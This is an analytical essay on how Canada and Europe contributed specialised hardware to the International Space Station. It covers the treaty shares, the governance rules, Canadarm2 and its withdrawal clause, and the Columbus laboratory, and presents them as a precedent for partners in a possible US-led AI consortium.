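# Specialised contributions by junior partners on the International Space Station, and what they suggest for an AI consortium

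## The station partnership and how a contribution became a right

The International Space Station is a research station in low Earth orbit where crews have lived since November 2000. The United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada built it and run it as partners. Eleven European governments count as one partner and act through the European Space Agency (ESA). The United States leads through its space agency, NASA, and has paid for most of the station. Canada, Europe and Japan are the junior partners. Canada supplied a robotic arm, Europe the Columbus laboratory and Japan the Kibo laboratory. In return, each received a fixed share of the station's use, places for its astronauts and a seat on the boards that run it.

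A similar bargain could arise in artificial intelligence if the United States led an AI consortium, a joint project of several states to build or run the most capable AI systems. Middle powers, meaning states with substantial technical and economic capacity that cannot individually match the United States or China, would have to decide what to contribute and what to ask for in return. The station is a useful precedent because its partners wrote down what each would receive for its contribution, to a tenth of a per cent.

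### From an invitation to a treaty

On 25 January 1984 President Ronald Reagan directed NASA to build a permanently crewed station within a decade and invited America's friends to join. *Together in Orbit* (Logsdon, 1998), a history of that invitation, shows that Europe, Canada and Japan were ready for it. They had been running their own studies of how they might use a station since 1982, while NASA warned them that it had no approved programme to offer.

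Europe also came to the partnership with a grievance over Spacelab, a laboratory it had built in the 1970s to fly in the cargo bay of the Space Shuttle, NASA's reusable spacecraft. NASA had first discussed several possible European contributions, then offered only this one, more or less on a "take it or leave it" basis. Europe paid for the first Spacelab and handed ownership to NASA, which undertook to buy at least one more. Development costs rose from an estimated $250 million to almost $1 billion, and NASA bought only one more, for $128 million. After a single joint mission with a free launch, Europe had to pay Shuttle fees whenever it wanted to fly the laboratory, and by the early 1980s it could not afford to. Europe gained experience in managing complex projects, which Logsdon counts as a substantial benefit, but no lasting right to use the laboratory.

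When ESA's ministers accepted the station invitation in January 1985, they attached conditions. They wanted a "genuine partnership", with European responsibility for one or more identifiable pieces of the station. They also wanted access to the whole station on terms as good as any user's, an agreed share of the running costs, and European goods and services to balance whatever America supplied. Europe could press for these terms because it now had its own rocket, Ariane, and France was ready to lead a separate European programme if the talks failed. Canada accepted in March 1985, at a summit in Quebec, and Japan's parliament voted money for the first design studies in April.

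Turning these acceptances into rules took three more years of what Logsdon calls "highly contentious" negotiation. The United States, Canada and the European governments signed an agreement on 29 September 1988, and Japan signed later. NASA also signed a separate memorandum of understanding with each partner. The preamble to NASA and ESA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1988) still included Reagan's promise of a station within a decade. The original partners invited Russia to join in December 1993, which led to another four years of talks. The present treaty, the Intergovernmental Agreement, dates from 29 January 1998. Assembly in orbit began that year and ended in 2011, according to the Canadian Space Agency's *Evaluation of Human Space Missions and International Space Station Utilization*.

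*Status of Multilateral Space Agreements in International and United States Law* (Gantt, 2002) describes three layers of rules, each of which must conform to the one above. The top layer is the treaty among governments. The second is four memoranda, one between NASA and each other partner, which fix shares, duties and decision rules. The third is a set of implementing arrangements for particular jobs and exchanges. The partners created no common fund and no separate organisation to own or run the station. Each pays for its own part, and NASA manages the whole. Junior partners have no station memoranda with each other, but changing a provision that affects a third partner's rights requires that partner's written consent.

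The treaty binds its parties under international law, but in American law it is an executive agreement, which the president concluded under authority Congress had already delegated. The administration took that route in 1988 partly because it doubted it could win a two-thirds Senate vote soon enough.

### Who supplies what

The treaty's full text is a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999). The treaty measures contributions in elements, the pieces of the station that a partner provides, owns and is responsible for. Article 1 ranks the partners by their elements. The United States and Russia produce elements that serve as the "foundation" of the station. Europe and Japan produce elements that will "significantly enhance" its capabilities. Canada's contribution is "an essential part".

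Canada gets a stronger word than Europe or Japan, even though its share is by far the smallest, because of the job its equipment was to do. Without Columbus or Kibo there would still be a station, with less room for research. Canada's equipment was to play the main part in assembling the station, maintaining its exterior and moving things around on it, so the other partners all planned around having it. The word also came with an obligation, since Canada alone agreed to leave its equipment in working order for the Americans if it ever withdrew.

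The annex, which the Government of Canada publishes with the treaty, divides the station's main elements into two kinds. Infrastructure elements, which make the station work, are the American and Russian core modules, the power supply, and the Canadian arm with its base. User elements are places to do research, such as Columbus, Kibo and the American and Russian laboratories. The United States and Russia supply both kinds. Europe and Japan supply user elements and cargo vehicles. Canada supplies infrastructure and has no laboratory.

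### From an element to a right

Article 1 of the treaty sets out the governing principle that a partner, by providing hardware elements, "acquires certain rights to use the Space Station" and takes part in managing it. A partner cannot acquire these rights by contributing only money or merely by being an ally.

A partner's rights begin with ownership of the element it contributes. Each partner registers its element as its own space object, keeps legal jurisdiction over it and manages its design within the agreed requirements. For patent purposes, an invention made in Kibo counts as made in Japan. These rights already go well beyond the arrangement for Spacelab, which became American property on delivery.

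Europe and Japan each own a laboratory on the station but give up part of its use in exchange for electricity, cooling, data links and people, few of which they supply themselves. Under Article 9 of the treaty, a partner that provides a user element keeps the use of it, except for the share that goes to the partners whose infrastructure keeps it running. The memoranda set Europe's share of the experiment space in Columbus at 51% and Japan's share of Kibo at 51%. In each laboratory NASA takes 46.7% and Canada 2.3%. NASA keeps 97.7% of its own laboratories and again gives Canada 2.3%. Russia is not part of this exchange and keeps all of its own research space and nearly all the resources it generates. In setting NASA's 46.7%, the partners counted its work managing the programme and fitting the pieces together, as well as the power and cooling it supplies.

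Canada is the clearest example of the principle. It has no laboratory of its own to keep a share of, so it receives space in the other partners' laboratories, except Russia's, in return for its robotic arm.

The partners divide the resources needed to run experiments as well as the space for them. They first set aside what the station needs to operate, then split the rest, on the non-Russian side, by fixed percentages called utilization shares: 76.6% to NASA, 12.8% to Japan, 8.3% to Europe and 2.3% to Canada. These shares apply to power and crew time, the two resources that NASA and the Canadian Space Agency's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) rationed from the start. Partners could use the others, such as cooling and data handling, without an allocation. Each share belongs to the partner and not to its laboratory, so Japan may use its electricity for an experiment in another partner's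 module if the annual plan allows it.

The memoranda contain the percentages but no formula for them, and the percentages do not match the expectations of the 1980s. In 1985 the Americans expected Europe to contribute about twice as much money as Japan. By 1998 Japan's share was one and a half times Europe's.

None of these rights takes effect on signing. Canada's share could begin only once the arm had passed its checks in orbit. NASA and ESA (1998) agreed the same rule for Columbus, and the duty to help pay the station's running costs starts then too. Once that duty starts, the partner gains the right to send astronauts. For Europe and Japan, the timing depended partly on the United States, because the Shuttle was to carry both laboratories into orbit. A Shuttle delay would postpone both their rights and their share of the running costs.

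Once the rights take effect, they are fairly secure. Each partner chooses its own users and submits a yearly plan. If the plan stays within the partner's share and does not clash technically with anyone else's, approval is automatic. NASA has no say over whether the science is worth doing. A partner may also barter or sell any part of its share and keep the proceeds, although all the partners must agree before an outsider uses a laboratory. The provider of an element judges whether a proposed use of it is peaceful, so Europe can refuse a use of Columbus that it considers military, even by NASA. But it cannot use this right to stop another partner from drawing on the station's shared electricity or crew time.

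### What 2.3% comes to

The memoranda provide for an eventual crew of seven, with three places for Russia and four for the other partners. The other partners divide those four places by the same percentages as the other resources. Four people aboard all year make 4 × 365 = 1,460 crew-days, and Canada's 2.3% share is about 34 crew-days a year. A six-month stay takes roughly 182 crew-days, so Canada needs a little over five years to accumulate enough for one stay.

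| Partner | Share of resources and of common costs | Research space | Crew-days a year, out of 1,460 | One six-month stay every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 76.6% | 97.7% of its own, 46.7% of Columbus and Kibo | about 1,118 | 2 months |
| Japan | 12.8% | 51% of Kibo | about 187 | 12 months |
| Europe | 8.3% | 51% of Columbus | about 121 | 18 months |
| Canada | 2.3% | 2.3% of the American, European and Japanese space | about 34 | 5 years 5 months |

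The rules let partners save up their shares of crew places. NASA and the Canadian Space Agency agreed that the partners would receive their places "over time", and not on each change of crew. If places were allotted at each change, a 2.3% share of four seats would be about a tenth of a seat, too little to send anyone.

Crew time for research is separate from a place on the crew, and much scarcer. The whole crew works to a single timetable under one commander. A Canadian aboard spends most of the day on the station's work or on other partners' experiments, and an American or Japanese astronaut may well run the Canadian ones. For its own research, Canada is entitled to 2.3% of the crew hours that remain after maintenance. If the four partners had 40 such hours a week between them, Canada would get about 55 minutes, Europe a little over three hours and Japan about five.

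The seven-person crew, and with it this division of four places, also had to wait until NASA had fitted out a living module and proved a rescue vehicle that could bring four people home. Until then the crew would number three, and the starting allocation gave half the places to NASA and half to Russia. The junior partners' entry would mean adjusting those halves. Their most visible benefit therefore had no fixed date and depended on two pieces of American hardware that did not yet exist.

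### Paying in goods and services

Each partner pays the full cost of developing its own element and cannot recover it from the others. Each also pays to keep its element working. The partners share the common costs of operating the station as a whole, which are the costs of joint planning, the control centres, and launching crews, food, water and air. Russia pays the part that supports its own elements. The other four divide the rest each year by the same percentages they use to divide the station's resources. Out of every $100 million they share, Canada owes $2.3 million, Europe $8.3 million, Japan $12.8 million and NASA $76.6 million.

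The partners agreed to keep payments between them to a minimum and to barter hardware or services instead. Europe can cover its share of the common costs by flying cargo to the station, providing communications or lending staff to the joint control centres. The day before the treaty was signed, Canada agreed to supply a second robot, a two-armed machine for finer work, along with other goods and services towards its share of the common costs.

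Barter appeals to smaller partners because a government can spend its money on its own engineers and firms, and the result is a machine they have built. The drawback is that NASA must agree to each offset, after consulting the other partners. A partner that provides cargo flights has to negotiate their value with NASA, which is also the customer, whereas a partner that paid in dollars would know when it had paid enough.

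Launch terms also differed between the two kinds of element. NASA took responsibility for the standard Shuttle launch of Canada's arm, while Europe and Japan had to reimburse NASA, in cash or in kind, for launching their laboratories.

A partner that fails to cover its part of the common costs may lose some of its share, after all the partners discuss it. But under Article 15 of the treaty, every financial obligation depends on the partner's own budget process, and each government promises only its "best efforts" to obtain the funds. Gantt argues that this phrase has some force. For the United States, he writes, the duty first applies when the president sends a budget to Congress, so the president should at least ask for the money. If Congress refuses, the United States is excused to that extent.

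The clause is the same for all five partners, but it affects them very unequally. If Canada's parliament withheld money, the penalty could fall on Canada's 2.3% share. If Congress withheld money for the living module, every partner would wait longer for its crew places, even though nobody had broken the treaty.

### Who decides

Panels with one member from each agency decide day-to-day questions by consensus. Questions they cannot settle go up to the Multilateral Coordination Board, where all five agencies sit and NASA's representative is the chair. NASA's agreements with the Canadian Space Agency and ESA describe the procedure in nearly identical words. The Board aims for consensus, but if its members cannot reach it in the time available, the chair may decide.

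Three limits protect a partner when the chair decides against it. First, the partner may take the matter to consultation, and until that ends it need not carry out the decision on its own elements. Second, the chair cannot decide questions that are "not primarily technical or programmatic", including those with a political side; these can only go to consultation. Third, the Board cannot alter rights that the memoranda specifically grant, so the chair cannot cut Canada's share from 2.3% to 1%.

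Suppose the chair overrules Europe's objection and orders a change in operations that would shut down experiments in Columbus for a month. Europe can ask for consultations and keep Columbus running as before in the meantime. But this right to hold back covers only a partner's own equipment, so Europe cannot stop NASA from making the change in American modules. Columbus also runs on electricity from American solar panels.

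Consultation starts with designated officials and moves up to the heads of the agencies and then to governments. If governments cannot settle the dispute, the parties may go to conciliation, mediation or arbitration, but only if they agree to it, so one side cannot take the case to a court or arbitrator alone. The memoranda also give no test for distinguishing political questions from programmatic ones. A large budget cut could count as either, and whether the American chair can make the final decision depends on which it is.

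The panel on crew matters rotates its chair and takes every decision by consensus, which makes it the most equal body in the partnership. In an orbital emergency, NASA decides what to do if no procedure exists and there is no time for the partners to agree. During construction, a separate board chaired by NASA controlled the station's design. A partner could appeal against the board's decisions. During an appeal, the partner could leave its own element unchanged, and NASA could go ahead with its own elements.

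Two gaps in the treaty mattered later. First, a partner planning a significant design change to its own element must notify the others if the change may affect them, and they may ask for consultations, but it does not need their consent. Second, the rights cover only the elements listed in the annex, so they give a partner no claim to a part in the next project. Even for future additions to the station, Article 14 expresses only the hope that all partners will share in them and does not oblige anyone to offer them a part.

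### Standing and leverage

Standing is a recognised place in a project, such as a seat on the Board, a share of the electrical power, an astronaut every five years or a flag on the hardware. Leverage is the ability to change what the leading state decides by giving or withholding something it needs. A partner can have a great deal of standing and very little leverage. The treaty and memoranda give the partners considerable standing. Europe did better than it had with Spacelab and got most of what its ministers had asked for in 1985, including responsibility for an identifiable element, a fixed share of the running costs and payment in kind. It did not get equal access to the whole station, since its guaranteed research space is in its own laboratory.

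In these documents, a partner's leverage is chiefly the right to hold back its own element, and the value of that right depends on how much the other partners need the element. If Europe held back Columbus, it would lose more than NASA, which would lose the use of 46.7% of one laboratory and still have its own. Holding back the arm while the station was half built would have been a stronger threat, because assembly was on the critical path, the set of items without which the whole programme stops or slips. Even then, the leverage would have depended largely on whether the United States could get the same work done another way, at what cost and after how long a delay.

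NASA's planners had considered the risk of depending on partners from the start. According to Logsdon, the agency decided in the 1970s that it did not want to rely on other countries for critical parts of the Shuttle, although it did accept a Canadian robotic arm. In November 1981 a NASA workshop decided that the station should be planned as if it were "a wholly U.S. effort", while still allowing for partners. NASA also preferred "clean" interfaces, meaning that foreign pieces would join the rest at a few simple points. Kenneth Pedersen, then its head of international affairs, favoured such pieces to limit the leakage of American technology. Whether or not anyone intended it, a module that plugs in cleanly is also easier to do without.

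The partners' leverage was political as well as technical. NASA officials told sceptical colleagues that foreign money would make a larger station possible and that foreign involvement would win support in the administration and in Congress. James Beggs, NASA's administrator, said in 1983 that other nations would then spend their resources cooperating with the United States rather than competing with it. A partner that threatened to leave could therefore weaken the station's support in Washington, even if the station could operate without that partner's laboratory. The threat was probably strongest in 1985, when Europe had its own rocket, a French proposal for an alternative and no hardware committed. By 1998 the junior partners had spent a decade designing equipment for this one station.

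## Canada and the robotic arm

Canada has the smallest share of the three junior partners, yet its contribution was the hardest for the other partners to do without. Astronauts and ground controllers used its Mobile Servicing System, a set of robots, to assemble much of the station, and they still use it for maintenance. If specialised hardware could give a small partner leverage as well as standing, Canada had the best chance of gaining that leverage. Dollar amounts below are Canadian unless marked otherwise.

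### From the Shuttle's arm to the station's

Canada got the job of building the station's robotic arm because it had already built a smaller one for the Shuttle. NASA invited Canada into the Shuttle programme in 1969, and Canadian industry delivered the first Shuttle arm, the Canadarm, in 1981, according to Defense Media Network's *Partnerships*. Astronauts used it to lift satellites out of the cargo bay and to retrieve them. The Canadian Space Agency's evaluation of its station robotics (2016) attributes Canada's place on the station to that record and to a skill in space robotics that the United States then lacked.

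Canada accepted Reagan's invitation in March 1985, before it had decided what to build. Talks with NASA that year led it to choose a servicing system based on Canadarm technology, according to SpaceQ, a Canadian space news site.

Canada's robotic system on the station has three parts. Canadarm2 is an arm almost 18 metres long with seven motorised joints, and it can move loads of up to 116 tonnes. Unlike the Shuttle's arm, which was fixed at the shoulder and returned to Earth after every flight, Canadarm2 stays in orbit and has a gripping hand at each end. It can hold the station with one hand, reach for the next fixture with the other and move along the hull end over end. For longer trips it rides on the Mobile Base System, a platform that runs on rails along the station's main girder. Dextre, a smaller robot with two arms, does finer work such as replacing failed units on the outside of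 the station. It can operate from the end of Canadarm2, from the mobile base or from the station itself.

To catch a cargo ship, an operator waits until the ship is holding its position close to the station, moves the arm's hand over a fixture on the ship's hull and closes the grip. The arm then pulls the ship in to a port. On spacewalks, an astronaut can stand in a foot restraint at the end of the arm and ride it to the work site. *Weekly ISS update* (Boucher, 2026) includes a picture of NASA's Jessica Meir doing this in the late summer of 2026.

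At first the crew operated Canadarm2 and Dextre from inside the station, with help from a support centre near Montreal. Controllers on the ground later learned to operate both robots, which saves scarce crew hours. The Canadian Space Agency ranks ground control as the most important innovation to come out of the work.

The arm is the main exception to NASA's preference for clean interfaces, since it handles every partner's hardware. Canada also depends on NASA to operate it. Under the 1998 memorandum between NASA and the Canadian Space Agency, the Americans supplied the cart that carries the arm's Canadian base along rails and the workstation from which the crew steers the arm. Canada agreed to train NASA's astronauts and ground staff on the system, so the Americans would know how to run it from the start.

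### Why assembly needed the arm, and what else could have done the work

The Shuttle brought the station up in pieces, and something had to lift each many-tonne piece out of the cargo bay and hold it in place while astronauts fastened it. According to SpaceQ, NASA put the Canadian system on the station's critical path. The memorandum gave it the "predominant role" in assembly and five other functions, including catching and berthing spacecraft and supporting spacewalkers.

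Canada's role was predominant, but NASA had other ways to do some of the work. The best was the Shuttle's own arm, which was Canadian-built but belonged to NASA. A Shuttle crew used it to join the station's first two modules in late 1998, more than two years before Canadarm2 reached orbit. But the arm worked only while a Shuttle was there, and it could reach only so far from the cargo bay. As the station's girder grew, its ends moved out of reach. Spacewalkers could fasten bolts and carry small items, but could not position a module. The memorandum also lists a Japanese arm and a Russian one, each part of its owner's section of the station.

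The remaining choice was to build an American replacement. The United States was capable of it. NASA had started work on its own dexterous robot, the Flight Telerobotic Servicer, in the 1980s before dropping it in 1991. But a replacement for the main arm would have needed years of design and testing, and Canada's bargaining power came mostly from that delay, which would have kept the other partners' modules on the ground.

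### The cuts of 1994 and the bargain over Dextre

Canada nearly tested that strength in 1994. Its Treasury Board had approved $1.114 billion in 1990 to build the system, with completion due in 2000, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Appendix A—Space Station program* (2002). The government then set out to cut the federal deficit, and its February 1994 budget announced a substantial reduction in Canada's part in the station. It considered leaving altogether, although it had already spent about $500 million.

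On 1 June a member of parliament asked how Canada could remain a partner while paying less over the next ten years, and the minister replied that negotiations with the Americans were complete (openparliament.ca). The two agencies had reached their "Arrangements for Enhanced Cooperation in Space" on 18 May. According to *The 1990's, The Second Long-Term Space Plan* (2017), a blog history of the Canadian programme, these cut the final cost of Canada's participation by $759 million but kept its commitment to supply the robotics. The arrangements also provided for launches of Canadian astronauts.

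Canada asked to pay less, kept its role and gained flights for its astronauts. Leverage probably explains some of this, because NASA would have struggled to replace the arm without a long delay. But NASA also had political reasons to keep Canada in. In June 1993 the House of Representatives had come within one vote of cancelling the station, and the departure of a founding partner a year later would have given the station's opponents a new argument. The terms of the deal do not show which consideration mattered more. Canada used its position to win better terms for itself, and nothing in those terms suggests a change to how the Americans designed or ran the station.

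The source of the $759 million saving is harder to identify. It probably did not come from the construction budget alone, since by 1998 Canada's commitment was $1.22 billion, more than the original figure. Much of the saving must have come from later running costs. This fits the 1998 memorandum, which made NASA responsible for repairing and overhauling the Canadian equipment and for supplying follow-on spares. If this was the relief Canada had won, part of it did not last, because by 2016 the Canadian Space Agency listed providing spares and repairing failed hardware among Canada's own obligations.

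The deal also left open whether Canada would build the robot Dextre. Prime Minister Jean Chrétien announced that it would on 8 April 1997, when he met President Bill Clinton in Washington. The news release, *Canada to Develop Super-Robotic "Canada Hand"* (1997), used a name that did not last. The day before the treaty, Canada agreed to supply Dextre towards its common operating costs.

Canada earned its 2.3% share by providing the arm and did not have to deliver Dextre first. Dextre helped cover the costs that came with the share. The government had just cut its space budget, so it had particular reason to prefer paying in Canadian work.

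Even under barter, Canada bore the cost of delays caused by others. The assembly schedule slipped in 1998 and 1999, which made the Canadian system more expensive. The Treasury Board raised the budget to $1.25 billion in February 2000, and by 2002 the estimate was $1.4 billion.

| Canadian element | Launch planned in the 1998 memorandum | Actual launch |
|---|---|---|
| Canadarm2 | 1999 | April 2001 |
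| Mobile Base System | 2000 | June 2002 |
| Dextre | 2002 | March 2008 |

### What Canada owes if it leaves

Any partner may leave the station treaty on a year's written notice, and the partners must then try to agree terms for its departure. The treaty adds little to this for Europe, Japan and Russia, but an extra paragraph, Article 28(3) in the text that the Government of Canada publishes, deals only with Canada.

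The paragraph describes Canada's contribution as "an essential part" of the station and for that reason requires Canada, if it withdraws, to "ensure the effective use and operation by the United States" of the Canadian elements. Canada meets this duty only if the Americans can work the arm. It must promptly hand over hardware, drawings, documentation, software, spares, tooling, special test equipment and any other necessary items that the United States requests. The word "necessary" limits the requests to some extent, but if the two governments disagreed about what was necessary, neither could take the other to arbitration without its consent.

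The second half of the paragraph requires the two governments to negotiate a withdrawal agreement quickly once Canada gives notice "for any reason". If the agreement transfers to the United States the elements needed to continue the programme, it must also give Canada "adequate compensation". Because the rule applies to withdrawal "for any reason", it makes no exception for American misconduct. Even if the United States cut the station so deeply that Canada's share became nearly worthless, and Canada left in protest, Canada would still have to leave behind a working arm.

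The treaty also does not make the handover of drawings and spares conditional on payment, and it sets no formula for adequate compensation. Under the plain wording, Canada would still have to keep the arm usable if talks on compensation stalled. A Canadian lawyer could argue that the two duties form a single bargain, and that Canada still owns the arm until an agreement transfers it. Canada might get a better price with that argument, but it would not be entitled to switch the arm off.

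A Canadian threat to leave therefore had little force once the arm was in orbit and working. NASA stood to lose mainly Canadian money and labour. The Canadian Space Agency spent $330.6 million on operating and maintaining the robots in the seven financial years to March 2015, or about $47 million a year. If Canada had left, the United States would have had to pay roughly that much, plus compensation. Canada would have lost its share of the station and what was then its only route to human spaceflight.

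The clause left Canada some leverage. It covers things, but a good part of what kept the arm working was the knowledge of engineers at the agency and at its main contractor, MDA, in Brampton, Ontario. NASA could have tried to hire the company directly, but it could not request the engineers as "items". If Canada had withdrawn before the arm was finished, an American firm could have used the drawings and tooling to take over the work, but only after a delay. The clause also applies only to withdrawal, so Canada could have stayed in the partnership and underfunded its robots without triggering it. The other partners could then have discussed reducing Canada's share, but that would have been slower and would not in itself have repaired the arm.

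Article 28(3) can also be read more favourably. Partners cannot normally recover the cost of their elements, but Canada has a promise of compensation if it leaves and its hardware stays. Europe had no such promise for Columbus. The promise had some value for a Canadian government that had nearly withdrawn in 1994.

The clause may also have helped Canada to get and keep the job. NASA had long been reluctant to rely on other countries for critical hardware, and members of Congress had reason to be at least as wary of a station that a foreign parliament could halt. A guarantee that the arm would stay whatever happened in Ottawa addresses that worry. This is an inference about motive, since the treaty does not mention Congress, but it fits the wording well. If it is right, Canada gave up most of its power to threaten the programme in exchange for a central role in it.

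### What Canada gained

The first benefit for Canada was an early start. Its rights depended on an arm that the station needed during construction, so they could begin in 2001, about seven years before Columbus and Kibo reached orbit. But the early crews of three had little time for anyone's research.

Astronauts are the benefit that most Canadians would recognise. Julie Payette became the first Canadian aboard the station in 1999, two years before Canadarm2 arrived. Her short Shuttle visit did not depend on the crew share that Canada later earned with the arm. Canada's four long stays are the clearest test of that share.

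| Astronaut | Launch | Time since the previous Canadian long stay began |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Thirsk | May 2009 | first |
| Chris Hadfield | December 2012 | 3 years 7 months |
| David Saint-Jacques | December 2018 | 6 years |
| Joshua Kutryk | October 2026 | 7 years 10 months |

The launches were on average about five years and nine months apart. Canada's 2.3% share implies one every five years and five months with a full crew of seven, so over the long run Canada received roughly what it was due under the memorandum. This is a respectable result, especially as the crew was smaller than seven for most of those years.

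The gaps have been lengthening, however, which the average does not show. Kutryk was originally to fly on Starliner, a crew ship that Boeing was developing for NASA. Starliner had problems in two uncrewed tests and again on its first flight with astronauts in 2024, and NASA eventually reassigned the whole crew of Kutryk's mission, as *Canadian astronaut Josh Kutryk finally flying to ISS after Boeing Starliner mishap* recounts. Canada could save up its entitlement, but it has no crew ship of its own and needed a seat on someone else's to use that entitlement.

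During the stay that began in December 2012, Hadfield became the first Canadian to command the station. A commander is responsible for the crew's safety and for carrying out the agreed programme of work, but the post gives the commander's government no extra vote on that programme. It did bring Canada considerable prestige. Canada also made good use of its robots to gain prestige, showing Canadarm2 and Dextre with an astronaut on the polymer five-dollar note issued in 2013.

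The industrial return is real but harder to measure. Building and maintaining the robots supported skilled jobs, particularly at MDA. A government announcement carried by SpaceNews (2000) describes three years of work in Brampton to supply spare parts and maintain the engineering expertise behind the arm. The Canadian Space Agency says three medical robots, NeuroArm, IGAR and KidsArm, also grew out of the programme. But other countries were developing space robotics, and people interviewed for the agency's evaluation described Canada's lead as "ours to lose" without continued federal money. Canada's reputation had brought invitations to join other missions, but the agency could not always afford to accept. Canada later drew on the same expertise when it offered a third arm, Canadarm3, for the lunar Gateway.

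The evaluation also found that partners saw Canada as having more international influence than its size would suggest. The agency was judging its own programme, partly through 25 interviews with people inside and outside it. Even if the finding is accurate, it is about reputation. Being respected in meetings is part of a partner's standing and may help it win an argument, but it gives the partner less power than being able to stop the work would.

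### The arm and the crew in 2026

On 27 May 2026 flight controllers in Houston noticed that one of Canadarm2's seven joints was drawing too much current and not moving properly. NASA and Canadian specialists concluded that the joint, in the arm's wrist, had failed. One of two spares was already stored outside the station. On 30 June Meir and another NASA astronaut, Chris Williams, replaced the 90-kilogram joint during a spacewalk of seven hours and twenty minutes, as Spaceflight Now's *Astronauts 'operate' on space station's broken robot arm* (2026) reports. They had to remove the arm's hand and two healthy joints to reach the broken one, then put those parts back. The Canadian astronaut Jenni Gibbons talked to them from mission control.

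The repair shows how closely the two countries work together to maintain the arm. American controllers found the fault, Canadian experts helped to diagnose it, and American astronauts fitted a part that was already in orbit. NASA could probably have managed a single repair like this without Canada. Keeping the arm working for years would be harder, because the supply of spares depends on someone refurbishing the old joints. The plan is to repair the failed joint on the ground and send it back up with another for future use.

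The arm remains important even though station assembly ended in 2011. NASA's Dragon cargo flights can dock without it, but Northrop Grumman's Cygnus ships need it to catch them. Bill Spetch, a NASA station manager, called the arm critical for operations and maintenance until the end of the station's life. NASA plans to retire the station by the end of 2030 and intends to keep repairing the arm until then.

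Kutryk launched on 1 October 2026 for a six-month stay, according to CP24's *Canadian astronaut takes off for six-month mission to International Space Station* (2026). The industry minister, Mélanie Joly, said it was "a big year for Canada" in The Weather Network's *Joshua Kutryk's ISS launch highlights Canada's role in space* (2026). Jeremy Hansen had already flown around the Moon that spring.

Boucher reported that in November Jessica Watkins of NASA, one of Kutryk's crewmates, packed the failed wrist joint into a Dragon cargo ship so that engineers could analyse it on Earth. The ship splashed down off California on 21 November, according to Jspace News' *Cargo Dragon splashes down off California, ending CRS-35* (2026). Boucher also reported that by 6 December the repaired arm had caught a Cygnus XL, the larger version of the Cygnus cargo ship, and that Kutryk was meanwhile talking to students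 in Winnipeg about growing food in space.

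## Europe and the Columbus laboratory

Europe joined the station with a much larger plan than Canada's and, for a few years, had a plausible way to do without the Americans. It ended up with one laboratory, Columbus, which the station could run without. NASA had a greater need for what Europe supplied to cover its share of the costs: two connecting modules, a series of cargo ships and, later, the engines and life support for an American Moon ship.

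### From a European station to one module

In Rome in January 1985, ESA's ministers accepted Reagan's invitation and approved studies for Columbus, a programme that Germany and Italy had proposed. One laboratory would attach to the American station. A similar module, with its own power supply and engines, could later fly alone, and Europe could build a small station from such pieces.

In November 1987, at The Hague, the ministers approved the full programme along with two projects strongly favoured by France, a heavier rocket called Ariane 5 and a small spaceplane called Hermes. Ariane 5 would launch Hermes, which would carry astronauts to the free-flying laboratory. Europe would then be able to send people into space, and give them somewhere to work, without American help.

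| Part of the 1987 plan | Purpose | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Attached laboratory | Research on the American-led station | Approved in a smaller form in 1995, launched in 2008 |
| Free-flying laboratory | Research in a separate orbit, with occasional crew visits | Dropped by 1992 |
| Polar platform | Observing the Earth | Became the basis of the satellite Envisat, launched in 2002 |
| Hermes | Carrying European crews | Ended, in effect, in 1992 |
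| Ariane 5 | Launching Hermes and heavy satellites | First flew in 1996 |

Money was the main reason for the cuts. Cost estimates for Columbus and Hermes kept rising while governments were still deciding how much to build. Germany, the largest contributor to Columbus, reunified in October 1990 and was soon sending more than 100 billion marks a year to its eastern states. France cared most about its rocket and spaceplane, and had little enthusiasm for a laboratory on another country's station. The ministers put off the hard decisions at Munich in 1991 and made most of them at Granada a year later.

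ESA's member states settled the remaining issues in Toulouse in October 1995. Germany got the attached laboratory, now just under seven metres long, and France got a cargo ship that would fly on Ariane 5. Italian industry built much of the laboratory.

The cuts probably explain much of why Europe's and Japan's shares of the station reversed, since Japan largely kept the laboratory it had planned. They also removed the alternative that had strengthened Europe's bargaining position in 1985. By 1995 Europe had no spaceplane and no free-flying laboratory, and the module it still planned to build was useless without a station to attach it to.

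### What owning a laboratory gave Europe

Columbus reached orbit aboard the Shuttle Atlantis in February 2008, and Canadarm2 lifted it out of the cargo bay and into place. In their 1998 memorandum, NASA and ESA had planned the launch for October 2002, but the loss of the Shuttle Columbia and American cuts to the station delayed it.

ESA registers Columbus on behalf of eleven governments, so jurisdiction is more complicated than for Japan or Canada. The treaty lets any of the eleven treat an invention made in the module as made on its own territory. Criminal jurisdiction depends first on a person's nationality, so a German astronaut is answerable to German courts anywhere on the station.

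Europe also runs the module from Oberpfaffenhofen, near Munich, where controllers look after its systems and talk to the crew about European experiments. However, Europe could not build the laboratory only to its own standards, because the memorandum required NASA to confirm that ESA's safety and testing plans for Columbus met or exceeded the station's overall requirements.

Columbus has room for ten racks of experiments, each about the size of a large refrigerator. Europe's 51% share is about five racks. NASA has nearly as many, and Canada has about a quarter of one. Other experiments sit outside the hull, where Airbus, the European aerospace company, added a commercial platform in 2020 and rents out places on it.

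The station could still operate without Columbus. Crews had lived there for more than seven years before the laboratory arrived, and it generates no power and does nothing to keep the station in orbit.

Columbus was valuable to Europe partly for its science and partly for the visibility it brought. A German and a French astronaut, Hans Schlegel and Léopold Eyharts, flew with the module to install it. Between 2009 and 2023, ESA's astronauts began about a dozen long stays under Europe's own 8.3% share. That is roughly one every fifteen or sixteen months, slightly more often than the one every eighteen months that the share implied. Italy obtained further flights through a separate agreement with NASA, under which it built cargo carriers for the Shuttle.

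### Two nodes for one launch

In exchange for NASA launching Columbus, ESA agreed in 1997 to supply some smaller equipment and two of the station's three nodes, later named Harmony and Tranquility. NASA therefore no longer had to pay to build these nodes, which are modules with ports on several sides where other modules attach. The Italian Space Agency managed the work for ESA, and the firm Alenia built both nodes in Turin.

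Europe received no extra share of the station for the nodes. The 1998 memorandum lists all three as NASA elements, although Italians were to build two of them.

The timing of the exchange also favoured NASA. Harmony arrived in Florida in June 2003, more than four years before Europe received the launch it was owed in return. For a while, the station's assembly depended on Europe, because Columbus and Kibo both attach to Harmony and could not be launched before it. But Europe could not have withheld Harmony without delaying its own laboratory, and it could no longer withhold the node once NASA owned it.

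*Lessons Learned and Recommendations on International Participation*, a report from NASA's Johnson Space Center (Jacobs and See, 2004), lists the nodes and a Japanese centrifuge as the two barters that ran into serious trouble.

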